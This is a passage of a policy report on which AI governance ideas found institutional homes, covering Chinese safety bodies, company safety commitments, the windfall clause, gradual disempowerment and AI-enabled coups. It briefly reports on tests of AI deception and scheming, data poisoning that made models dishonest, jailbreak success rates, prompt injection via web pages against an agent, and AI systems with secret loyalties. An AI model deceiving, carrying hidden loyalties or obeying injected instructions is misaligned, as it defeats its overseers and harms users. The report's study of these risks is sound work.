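Defenders of university centers also point to the people the centers train. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) describes the initiative as a training hub for careers in government, industry and civil society, with affiliates in senior roles at the EU AI Office and AISI. One affiliate, Claire Dennis, joined AISI to lead strategy for the International AI Safety Report. Another, Leonie Koessler, went to the AI Office on secondment.

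These moves are weak evidence about training, since an affiliate may have learned the work elsewhere. The first students in Oxford's technical programme are unlikely to finish before 2028, so it is too early to judge the doctorates by the jobs they lead to.

Sandberg includes a photograph of nine people from the 2017 launch of FHI's governance programme. Five of them, including Jade Leung, Carrick Flynn and Dafoe, went on to work on AI or public policy at other institutions, and a sixth, Garfinkel, went on to run the center that grew out of the programme. They might have done so without FHI, but it gave several of them an early job in a field that had few jobs.

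Other employers benefited from hiring FHI's researchers, but after 2020 FHI could rarely replace those who left. By June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size.

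## Chinese research bodies and frontier AI safety

Chinese universities are much closer to government than Oxford or Berkeley are. Their presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and their professors often advise senior leaders. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight institutions that represents China abroad as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Tsinghua University in Beijing provides its address and telephone number.

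*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the network's origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. The table covers four members of the network and two bodies outside it.

| Body | What it is | Main work on frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University with several relevant institutes | Safety benchmarks, policy research, and security talks with American think tanks |
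| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | A risk framework, and tests of frontier models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A safety benchmark, and voluntary company commitments |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Government-backed research center | Conferences, and adversarial testing with Singapore |
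| TC260 (outside the network) | National standards committee | Safety standards and a governance framework |
| Concordia AI (outside the network) | Independent organization in Beijing | Risk monitoring, newsletters, and meetings between Chinese and foreign experts |

The other members are Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last surprised Singer and colleagues because it has little connection with AI. It supports industry associations, so its role may be to coordinate the network or represent the companies that build AI.

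Concordia AI has the clearest personal link to the early agendas, since Dafoe thanked its chief executive, Brian Tse, in 2018. CAICT has its own history of work on AI security, and published a framework for it that same year. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the Mandarin word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese report on AI *anquan* may be about hacking, banned political topics or loss of human control, so its title is poor evidence that its publisher has taken up a frontier safety question.

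### How CnAISDA came about

A few Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. Their concern appeared in an official document in 2021, before the Bletchley summit, when an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Regulators spent the next two years mainly on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive chatbot output.

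In 2023 leading Chinese scientists signed two international statements about extreme risks from AI. That November a vice minister led China's delegation to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and China signed the summit declaration. The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at the summit, which motivated some Chinese experts to set up a Chinese counterpart, according to Singer and colleagues. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024.

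A month later the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". They did not specify which risks it should cover, and the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and international norms. Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute, and new bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai. That September, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed the United Nations a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used. Zeng's own Beijing safety institute was not among CnAISDA's eight members, although CnAISDA listed him as an expert on its website.

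Singer and colleagues give much of the credit to three policy entrepreneurs at Tsinghua. Fu Ying brought diplomatic experience as a former vice minister of foreign affairs and became the network's public advocate. Andrew Yao brought scientific prestige as China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and he told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Xue advised the State Council, China's cabinet, and had already worked on AI rules for the science ministry.

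The network launched in Paris in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit. Because it was a network, the government did not have to choose between competing institutions, and Canada, France and India had already built networks of their own. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order, possibly because foreign and domestic audiences have different priorities.

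There is good evidence that the foreign institutes influenced CnAISDA's creation. Its founding text cites them and lists their work as evaluation, research and standard setting. The UK institute's original official functions included evaluation and research. There is no comparable evidence that an agenda document influenced CnAISDA's creation, and Chinese scientists' concern about AI predates the summit. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a part in international discussions. China had been absent from the foreign institutes' international network, though DigiChina could not establish whether the lack of a Chinese institute was the reason.

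### A network that borrows its staff

Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it. But the network was not set up to test models or do much independent research.

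CnAISDA's workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 was more technical than its launch. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including foreign embassy officials and conference delegates from the UK and the US. Yao presented his team's safety benchmarks and its work on automating frontier model evaluation. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory described a model for grading how mature an organization's safety practices are.

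The network now says it will continue research on evaluation and promote safety standards, as well as hold international talks. So far, though, the change is in what members discuss under CnAISDA's name. All the technical work presented at the workshop came from member institutions, and the institute's account mentions no staff or budget belonging to CnAISDA.

CnAISDA's own work still counts as a project on the four-grade scale because the organization has no known staff or budget of its own, though some of its members are further along.

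### Coloured zones in Shanghai

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The laboratory then used it to assess models in seven areas: cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Together they divide models into three zones:

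| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control the release |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both |

Every recent model that the laboratory tested in 2025 fell into the green or yellow zone, so none crossed a red line. The framework ties each result to an action, whereas many published test scores are not tied to any. But the laboratory cannot stop another developer from releasing a model, and the framework's lines depend on judgement.

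Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners built PACEbench, a test of AI hacking ability, because they thought existing tests were too easy and artificial. Its tasks include several connected computers, some of which may not be vulnerable, and real defensive software. An AI agent has to find a target and combine several attacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the researchers tested seven frontier models. Some could exploit a single weakness, but they did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past the defences.

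The researchers concluded in 2025 that the models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. This was before Anthropic's Mythos model, so the finding is weak evidence about current systems. The laboratory has since added 17 more complex scenarios and retested other risks. It found that newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. In its deception tests, contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. It has also begun to study how agents change as they add to their own memory and tools.

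Elmgren and colleagues considered the 2025 evaluations a significant step because Chinese researchers had previously done little work on deception or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory also used Inspect, AISI's testing software, which is stronger evidence of foreign influence than a shared list of risks. Because the same institution has run repeated rounds of tests, this work meets the conditions for a programme on testing for dangerous capabilities.

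### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version covered speculative subjects, including whether models seek power or are hostile to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found that the updated results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the piece, later acknowledged that he had missed CAICT's tests of coding models and that the benchmark as a whole had not narrowed this far.

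CAICT's tests in July 2025 covered 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to Concordia AI, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. Models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced methods to get around their safeguards. These percentages don't measure how much the models added to what the same people could do without AI.

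In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, its largest revision of the benchmark so far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the new subjects:

- **Frontier safety.** Self-awareness, deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous fields.
- **Particular settings.** Risks in sectors such as energy, finance and transport.
- **New applications.** AI agents and the platforms that run them.

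CAICT's first results of 2026 covered only agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

The way CAICT recruits companies may widen this gap. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round in which companies register their products and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. A company has more reason to seek a certificate for a safe smartphone assistant than to volunteer for a test of whether its model would deceive its supervisors. CAICT also anonymises most results, so a hospital choosing a model usually cannot tell which ones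 did badly.

CAICT runs an AI safety testing programme with a named benchmark and regular results. Its uptake of loss of control as a research topic is harder to grade. The benchmark includes the topic, but without published tests this counts only as a mention.

### Content, agents and standards

Chinese regulators are strictest about AI models producing forbidden content, a risk that is not on any of the Western agendas. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, registration requires a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 categories, and a large set of test questions. The model must refuse forbidden questions without refusing too many ordinary ones. Companies had made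 more than 6,000 filings by March 2026.

The law requires this work, called content security, so Chinese safety companies can sell it as a service instead of depending on donors. Vendors quoted ChinaTalk's reporter between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing. Some of these companies, such as RealAI, also publish research on loss of control, but regulators rarely ask about that or about weapons. The filing system will therefore support frontier safety research only if regulators start to require it.

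Chinese bodies took up agent security after OpenClaw, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about some versions of OpenClaw on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which became popular on social media. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

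OpenClaw's sudden growth explains the official attention better than any research agenda does, although some of the work had started before the product became popular, and 13 companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February. The American guidance on agents that October also followed a visible problem.

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group on AI safety. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing had handled most of this work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9, and its vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and an official from a police research institute. CnAISDA also lists Zhou and Wei as experts. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks "in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results.

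Four days later, TC260 published priorities that were closer to regulators' immediate needs. They were the classification of AI applications, assessments of the maturity of companies' safety practices, humanlike chat services, agents, safeguards, and data protection. None explicitly mentions biological weapons or loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory's maturity model, presented at the CnAISDA workshop in July, addresses the priority on maturity assessments, so the laboratory may influence standards through its director's position.

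Work on agents could eventually bring loss of control into the standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on agent security that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report concentrates on data leaks, misuse of tools and failures that spread between systems. But it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against an agent that ignored its instructions for any reason.

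TC260 had dealt with frontier risks in its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* calls the first of its kind in China. The second version, from September 2025, warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. The only remedy it offered, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, was better assessment of how security flaws spread. Open-source risks are a difficult subject for Chinese officials because many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Protecting model weights from theft, one of the twelve agenda items, doesn't help when the weights are already public.

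Fu Ying has defended releasing AI models openly, arguing that this makes it easier for outsiders to find faults, though she accepts that open models may be easier to misuse. Two legal scholars at Tongji University proposed a permanent center to assess open models, which would give more attention to those that are both capable and widely available. The center could decide which models were too dangerous to publish.

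### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track models from Chinese and foreign developers. It gives each model a risk index for cyber-attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports how much the highest index in each area rose over the previous year.

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
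|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures track a cumulative maximum, which can never fall, so they don't measure the industry as a whole. If the highest cyber index had been 50 and one new model scored 65.5, the maximum would rise by 31 per cent even if every other developer had made its models safer. The trends for separate model families are more informative. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed at low risk in all four areas, while the risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in some areas.

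In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July. By August, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests in version 2.0 could account for part of the rise, so the danger may not have grown by the same factor.

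The monitor counts as a programme because Concordia AI has staff for it and has published several sets of results. Concordia AI can also criticise Chinese developers by name, which CAICT usually avoids. However, it is not a fully independent check on Shanghai AI Laboratory, because it helped write the laboratory's framework.

### Company promises and the DeepSeek dispute

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. That December, China's AI Industry Alliance, for which CAICT provides the secretariat, released a domestic version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. It covers safety teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency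 and research.

Singer (2025) saw this as convergence in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The Seoul commitments were probably the model, since they came first and their contents are similar. But Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

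They also wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments in July 2025. A reader objected in a comment on the article that the July document was only a work plan, which no company had yet signed. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out their original commitments, and linked to CAICT's page of disclosures.

CAICT's description of the July document supports part of each account. According to a Chinese news report, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, released it with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. The document added promises on international cooperation and frontier risks, so it was more than a work plan. But research bodies launched it, and CAICT described disclosures and testing with the companies as the next step. DeepSeek's absence is therefore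 evidence, at most, that the company had not yet publicly endorsed the additions, not that it had withdrawn from anything.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the safety survey used for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 company grades. xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer it either, so the lack of response was not limited to Chinese companies.

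### Diplomacy or convergence

The argument that China's interest in frontier safety is mainly diplomatic rests on the role of CnAISDA, which was built to represent China abroad and places no duties on developers at home. Domestic policy has put growth first, and the rules with real penalties are mostly about political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and that freer societies would consider some of what the state calls safety unsafe. A foreign institute could therefore agree with Chinese researchers on how to test models for bioweapons risk while rejecting most of a Chinese regulator's definition of a safe model.

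CAICT's own priorities support this view to some extent. In a November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over very advanced AI a "medium-low" priority because it thought this would be very severe but was unlikely to happen soon. It ranked data leaks by chatbots higher, at medium. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

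Ranking risks by technological maturity as well as likelihood is a reasonable way to divide a testing budget among present dangers, but it works against preparing early because it lowers the rank of any risk from systems that nobody has built yet. Dafoe had made the opposite choice. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws and values.

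Diplomacy explains the CnAISDA network better than it explains Chinese institutions' safety tests. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month by Chinese researchers in the six months before May 2024, well before CnAISDA opened. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on deception and self-replication took far more effort than a diplomatic statement would have needed. CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark three months after ranking it low.

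The sources of the work differ by subject:

| Subject | Origin | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Largely borrowed | Similar risks and methods, and AISI's software |
| Company safety commitments | Borrowed, then adapted | A domestic version seven months after Seoul |
| Human control of AI | Domestic and foreign | Official norms in 2021, before the summits |
| Content security | Domestic | Chinese law and the Party's control of information |
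| Agent security | Mainly domestic | Official warnings after OpenClaw spread |

Senior politicians have also taken more interest. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and made his first known reference specifically to loss of control over AI. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about what it meant. Rebecca Arcesati thought it did not clearly show concern about AI systems with the wrong goals, because Chinese officials use "control" in several senses. Xiaomeng Lu saw a real change in stance, now that Chinese models were close to the frontier, but left open whether the motive was strategic.

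Legal scholars have proposed stronger measures. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council to have the power to suspend AI development that threatens human survival. China has no general AI law that could contain such a power, and Zhou accepts that lawyers disagree about whether it needs one.

The best evidence of convergence would be a Chinese developer changing a release because of a frontier risk test. Concordia AI's newsletters from autumn 2026 report a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and new limits on cyber-attacks in Moonshot AI's Kimi. If either company had acted because a model crossed one of the Shanghai framework's yellow lines, the framework would have affected a commercial decision that was not made for a diplomatic audience.

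## Agenda items that never found an institutional home

By 2026, public bodies in London, Washington and Brussels and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai were testing AI models for dangerous capabilities or paying contractors to do so. Several other subjects from the early agendas still had no obvious programme or mandate: the windfall clause, ideal governance, the slow loss of human influence to AI, AI-assisted seizures of power, and an international agency or joint laboratory for advanced AI.

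AISI, CAISI, RAND's CAST, GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative all publish their teams, tasks or research areas, and none of them lists a team for any of these five subjects. Although these are the most likely places to find such work, this does not prove that the subjects have no institutional home, because the lists leave out secret work and individual interests. Any of the 11 research scholars GovAI took on in 2025, for example, could be studying one of the five without a team of that name. Economics departments and trade unions may also work on some of the same questions under other headings.

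### The windfall clause

In 2018 Dafoe suggested that people might agree to share future wealth while nobody yet knew who would own it. He and five GovAI colleagues then proposed a contract for doing this in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, and would sign before any of them had a serious chance of earning such sums. The share would rise with a company's profits as a proportion of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

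| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in that band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion:

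(0.01 × 2,412) + (0.2 × 2,320) ≈ $488 billion a year

That is almost a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the promise would still have been cheap in 2019. They put the expected cost at roughly $650 million for a company with a 1 per cent chance of ever owing the money, using a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year. (At exactly 10 per cent from 2019, the cost is closer to $1 billion.) For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in cash.

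They used the same reasoning to argue that American company law would allow the clause, because courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurdly high pay if anyone had foreseen it.

The low cost depends on long odds and a distant date. Suppose that the chance of owing the money is 10 per cent and that payments start in 15 years. At the same discount rate, the expected cost is

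0.1 × (488 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1.1¹⁵ ≈ $117 billion

A company therefore becomes less willing to sign as the clause becomes more relevant to it. No AI developer appears to have signed. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists the clause among several ways to distribute AI profits, which counts as a "mention" on the four-grade scale.

O'Keefe and colleagues discussed two objections to the clause. They accepted that a tax, spent by elected governments, might be better than a private promise. But a willing company could adopt a clause without the political majority that tax reform needs, and the clause could send money across borders. They also worried that companies would use accounting tricks or break the promise, and thought careful drafting could prevent only some of this.

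The Windfall Trust is the best attempt to give the wider question of sharing AI's gains an institutional home. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share, with the first payments going to the people most at risk. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, the trust's founding researcher, calls the original clause "likely insufficient for today's landscape" because companies can shift or hide profits and delay reaching a threshold. She considers public stakes in AI companies, payments by firms that replace much of their workforce, and taxes on capital. The money would fund a global dividend, much as Alaska pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil revenues.

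The Windfall Trust has also begun to work at national level. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policy proposals and a plan to help individual countries prepare. The trust has a founding researcher, several outputs and a team that it was building by 2024. This just about qualifies as a programme, so the sharing of AI's gains no longer counts as an item without an institutional home. The clause itself still does, because Yelizarova thinks it would need significant redesign.

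Companies that might one day owe a windfall have started paying for this research. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces $1 million for 14 six-month projects, or about $71,000 each on average. The recipients include the Windfall Trust, whose grant is for working groups in the US, the UK, Canada, the EU and Latin America, and another on international coordination. The trust is unlikely to depend on a grant of that size, but OpenAI, a possible future payer, is now one of its donors.

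In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announce a much larger sum, an initial $250 million from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and list "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among the ideas worth testing. The foundation is also building its own team, which could become the best-funded home for the subject, though the announced money and hiring do not yet amount to a programme.

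### The profit caps that OpenAI removed

OpenAI adopted a rule with a similar purpose in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn, so that returns above the caps would go to its nonprofit. The caps limited each investor's return, while the windfall clause depends on a company's share of the world economy, but both bind a company before anyone knows how much it will have to give up. The four grades of uptake don't fit a rule of this kind because they measure work on a question, but the caps were the closest the clause came to an institutional home.

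In 2025 OpenAI dropped its profit caps. The Information reported that this reopened the possibility of selling shares to the public, which its investors generally wanted. The newsletter Obsolete judged the restructuring a relative win for the nonprofit's control of the company but "an enormous loss on the profit caps", which might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars. The nonprofit will get some extra equity if the company does very well.

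OpenAI's foundation also pledged $25 billion for health, curing diseases and helping society cope with AI, according to Beatrice Nolan in Fortune (2025). That is a hundred times what Siddarth and Zaremba announced for economic futures. The pledge may do more good than caps that might never have paid anything. But the foundation chooses what to spend the money on, whereas the caps would have tied the amount to OpenAI's success. The timing also fits the reasoning behind the windfall clause, since OpenAI accepted the caps when large profits looked remote and removed them once such profits looked likely.

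### Ideal governance and positive visions

Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed part of his agenda, but he thought the relevant experts already existed. He wanted scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion to study values. He pointed to political science and public choice, the mathematical study of how groups decide, for work on institutions, and advised the field to recruit experts from these disciplines instead of "trying to reinvent good governance".

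Dafoe reasoned that if safe AI would bring vast benefits to everyone, rivals are foolish to fight over their shares when the fight makes safe AI less likely. He wanted a simple positive vision that would convey this to people who had never thought about it. The closest he came was a footnote suggesting one name, "Paretotopia", after the economist's term for a change that leaves nobody worse off.

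The field's best attempt at producing hopeful accounts of the future seems to be a Worldbuilding contest at the Future of Life Institute. The institute's page *Anna Yelizarova* lists her as the leader of both the contest and the Windfall Trust. A contest is a bounded piece of work, so it counts as a project rather than an institutional home. This item's lack of a home is less certain than that of the others, because groups outside AI governance also publish hopeful accounts of the future, and some may employ people to do it.

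The most likely obstacle is that nobody can say when the work is finished. A funder can check whether a team has built a test for hacking ability, but has no such way to decide whether a vision is good enough to justify two more years of salaries. Popularity is an unreliable measure, because a vision may appeal to everyone by leaving out whatever people disagree about.

### From value erosion to gradual disempowerment

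Dafoe's idea of value erosion through competition goes back at least to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. It attracted new attention with *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025), which explains how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system escapes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have had to take account of people partly because they depended on people. If AI systems come to produce most economic value and do much of the governing, that dependence weakens. Society can then drift away from what people want even if each system follows its instructions correctly.

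Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would correct each other, and their example is relevant to every plan to share AI's profits. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People then depend on the government for their living, but the government no longer needs their taxes, which had given it a reason to listen to them. A fund outside any one state might avoid part of this problem, although somebody would still have to control the fund.

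"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes several measurements, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws. It describes most limits on AI as stopgaps, because companies have reasons to get around them and a country that gives up AI's economic benefits may fall behind others that don't.

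Some data exists, though on a much smaller scale than the theory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found potential for disempowerment in some of them. Users rated conversations higher when that potential was greater, so developers may make the problem worse if they train assistants to win approval. The study covers individuals in particular situations, and such data could not show whether voters are losing influence over a parliament.

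Gradual disempowerment also needs a clearer definition. One open question Kulveit and colleagues list is how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework that defines the concept, even for military systems alone. Without a definition, researchers could disagree about whether an army's officers had lost control or acquired better tools.

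ACS Research, a small group that studies AI, advertised for a Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow in 2025. It offered contracts of one or two years in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and wanted a polymath whose skills could range from economic modelling to historical analysis. ACS warned applicants that some of its topics "don't have great feedback loops". Without evidence that ACS filled the post and published more than once on the subject, the work counts as a project, though the advertisement suggests that ACS was developing a programme.

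The breadth of the question is also an obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues want contributions from economists, political scientists, sociologists, anthropologists and specialists in complex systems, but a university department normally hires from one of these fields. A two-year contract is also short for studying a process that might take decades.

### Seizing power with AI

Nobody has to intend gradual disempowerment. An AI-assisted seizure of power does need someone to plan it, which makes it easier to study. Dafoe had put the shift of power towards leaders first among his four sources of catastrophe. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways it could happen:

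- The heads of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that others would struggle to detect.
- A few people could have sole access to the capabilities that a coup requires, either because one AI project is far ahead or because a small group controls a leading project.

This report has a personal link to the agenda, in which Dafoe thanked Rose Hadshar in 2018. It is also much more specific than the agenda. Parliaments could decide whom military AI must obey, a testing institute could look for secret loyalties in AI models, and a company could stop any one executive from using its best model without supervision.

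Davidson, who works at Forethought, lists AI-enabled coups as one of the two main themes of his recent research. Given the report and his continuing interest, the project needs only a second substantial output to become a programme. It comes closest of the five items to having an institutional home, because at least one organization pays someone to think about it.

The British government has not gone beyond Donelan's brief mention of the subject in 2023. Davidson worked at AISI before he joined Forethought, and may have found the subject easier to pursue at a nonprofit.

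Political difficulty explains the gap better than a lack of expertise. Political scientists have studied coups for decades, and AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with how people stage them without AI. But an official who commissioned this research would be asking how their own minister might abuse power. A leader who took the danger seriously might also respond by putting allies in charge of AI companies, which would increase the risk for everyone else.

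### An international agency or joint laboratory

The network of safety institutes does a small part of the job that Dafoe imagined for the weakest of his four international bodies, but it sets no binding standards for companies or states. The strongest body would have a monopoly on dangerous AI. Dafoe modelled it on the Atomic Development Authority, which American planners proposed in 1946 to control dangerous nuclear materials worldwide. He suggested studying why that plan failed and why later efforts led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, so researchers had historical evidence to start from.

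The best recent attempt at a joint laboratory is the Oxford blueprint for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. It counts as a project because it is a single paper. The blueprint leaves out the US and China, which makes the plan more practical but unlike the agency Dafoe had in mind. Prime Minister Burnham's call for an international agreement on independent checks counts as a mention.

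Researchers can easily study international institutions for governing AI, but states would have to give up some of their power to create them. Dafoe asked what might persuade great powers to give up enough. No single official can create an international body, and each of the leading AI powers can refuse to join. An agency's prospects also depend partly on verification.

### How verification found a home

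For about six years verification, much like the proposed agency, had no clear institutional home. In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team that works on it. Harack and colleagues at Oxford published their long study the following year, and Oxford has since added a hardware stream. MIRI's team is the clearest home because it has its own staff and remit.

Treaty talks had not begun, so official demand cannot explain the change. By 2025 researchers had divided Dafoe's broad question into specific kinds of agreement and devices for data centres. Engineers can design and test such devices, and donors can pay for prototypes.

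The dates do not prove that better questions attracted the money, because philanthropic spending on AI was growing at the same time and American limits on chip exports had made officials think about where AI chips were located. Either could have brought researchers to verification, and those researchers could then have made the question more precise.

### Comparing the explanations

The table applies five possible explanations to each case. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably move by one step.

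| Case | Nobody able to act | No discipline or data | Pay-off later than a grant allows | Cost to whoever adopts it | Poorly specified question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ideal governance and positive visions | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AI-enabled coups | No | No | No | Yes | No, since 2025 |
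| International agency or joint laboratory | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Verification, which found a home in 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, until about 2024 |
| OpenAI's profit caps, removed in 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A lack of disciplines or data is the weakest explanation for why these items never found an institutional home. Dafoe could name the relevant fields in 2018, and drafting the windfall clause required no new science. Distant benefits and the absence of anyone able to act each fit more of the cases, but both also apply to verification, which found a home anyway.

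The other two explanations work best together because they account for different failures. An item does not become a programme if its question is poorly specified, because employers cannot tell what to hire for. However well researchers specify an idea, it does not become a mandate or a binding rule if governments would have to give up too much to adopt it. Verification became a programme once engineers could define the task, but no state has yet accepted an inspection. The study of coups is close to becoming a programme but far from becoming a mandate. A government would give up almost nothing by adopting a positive vision, but nobody knows how to produce one on request.

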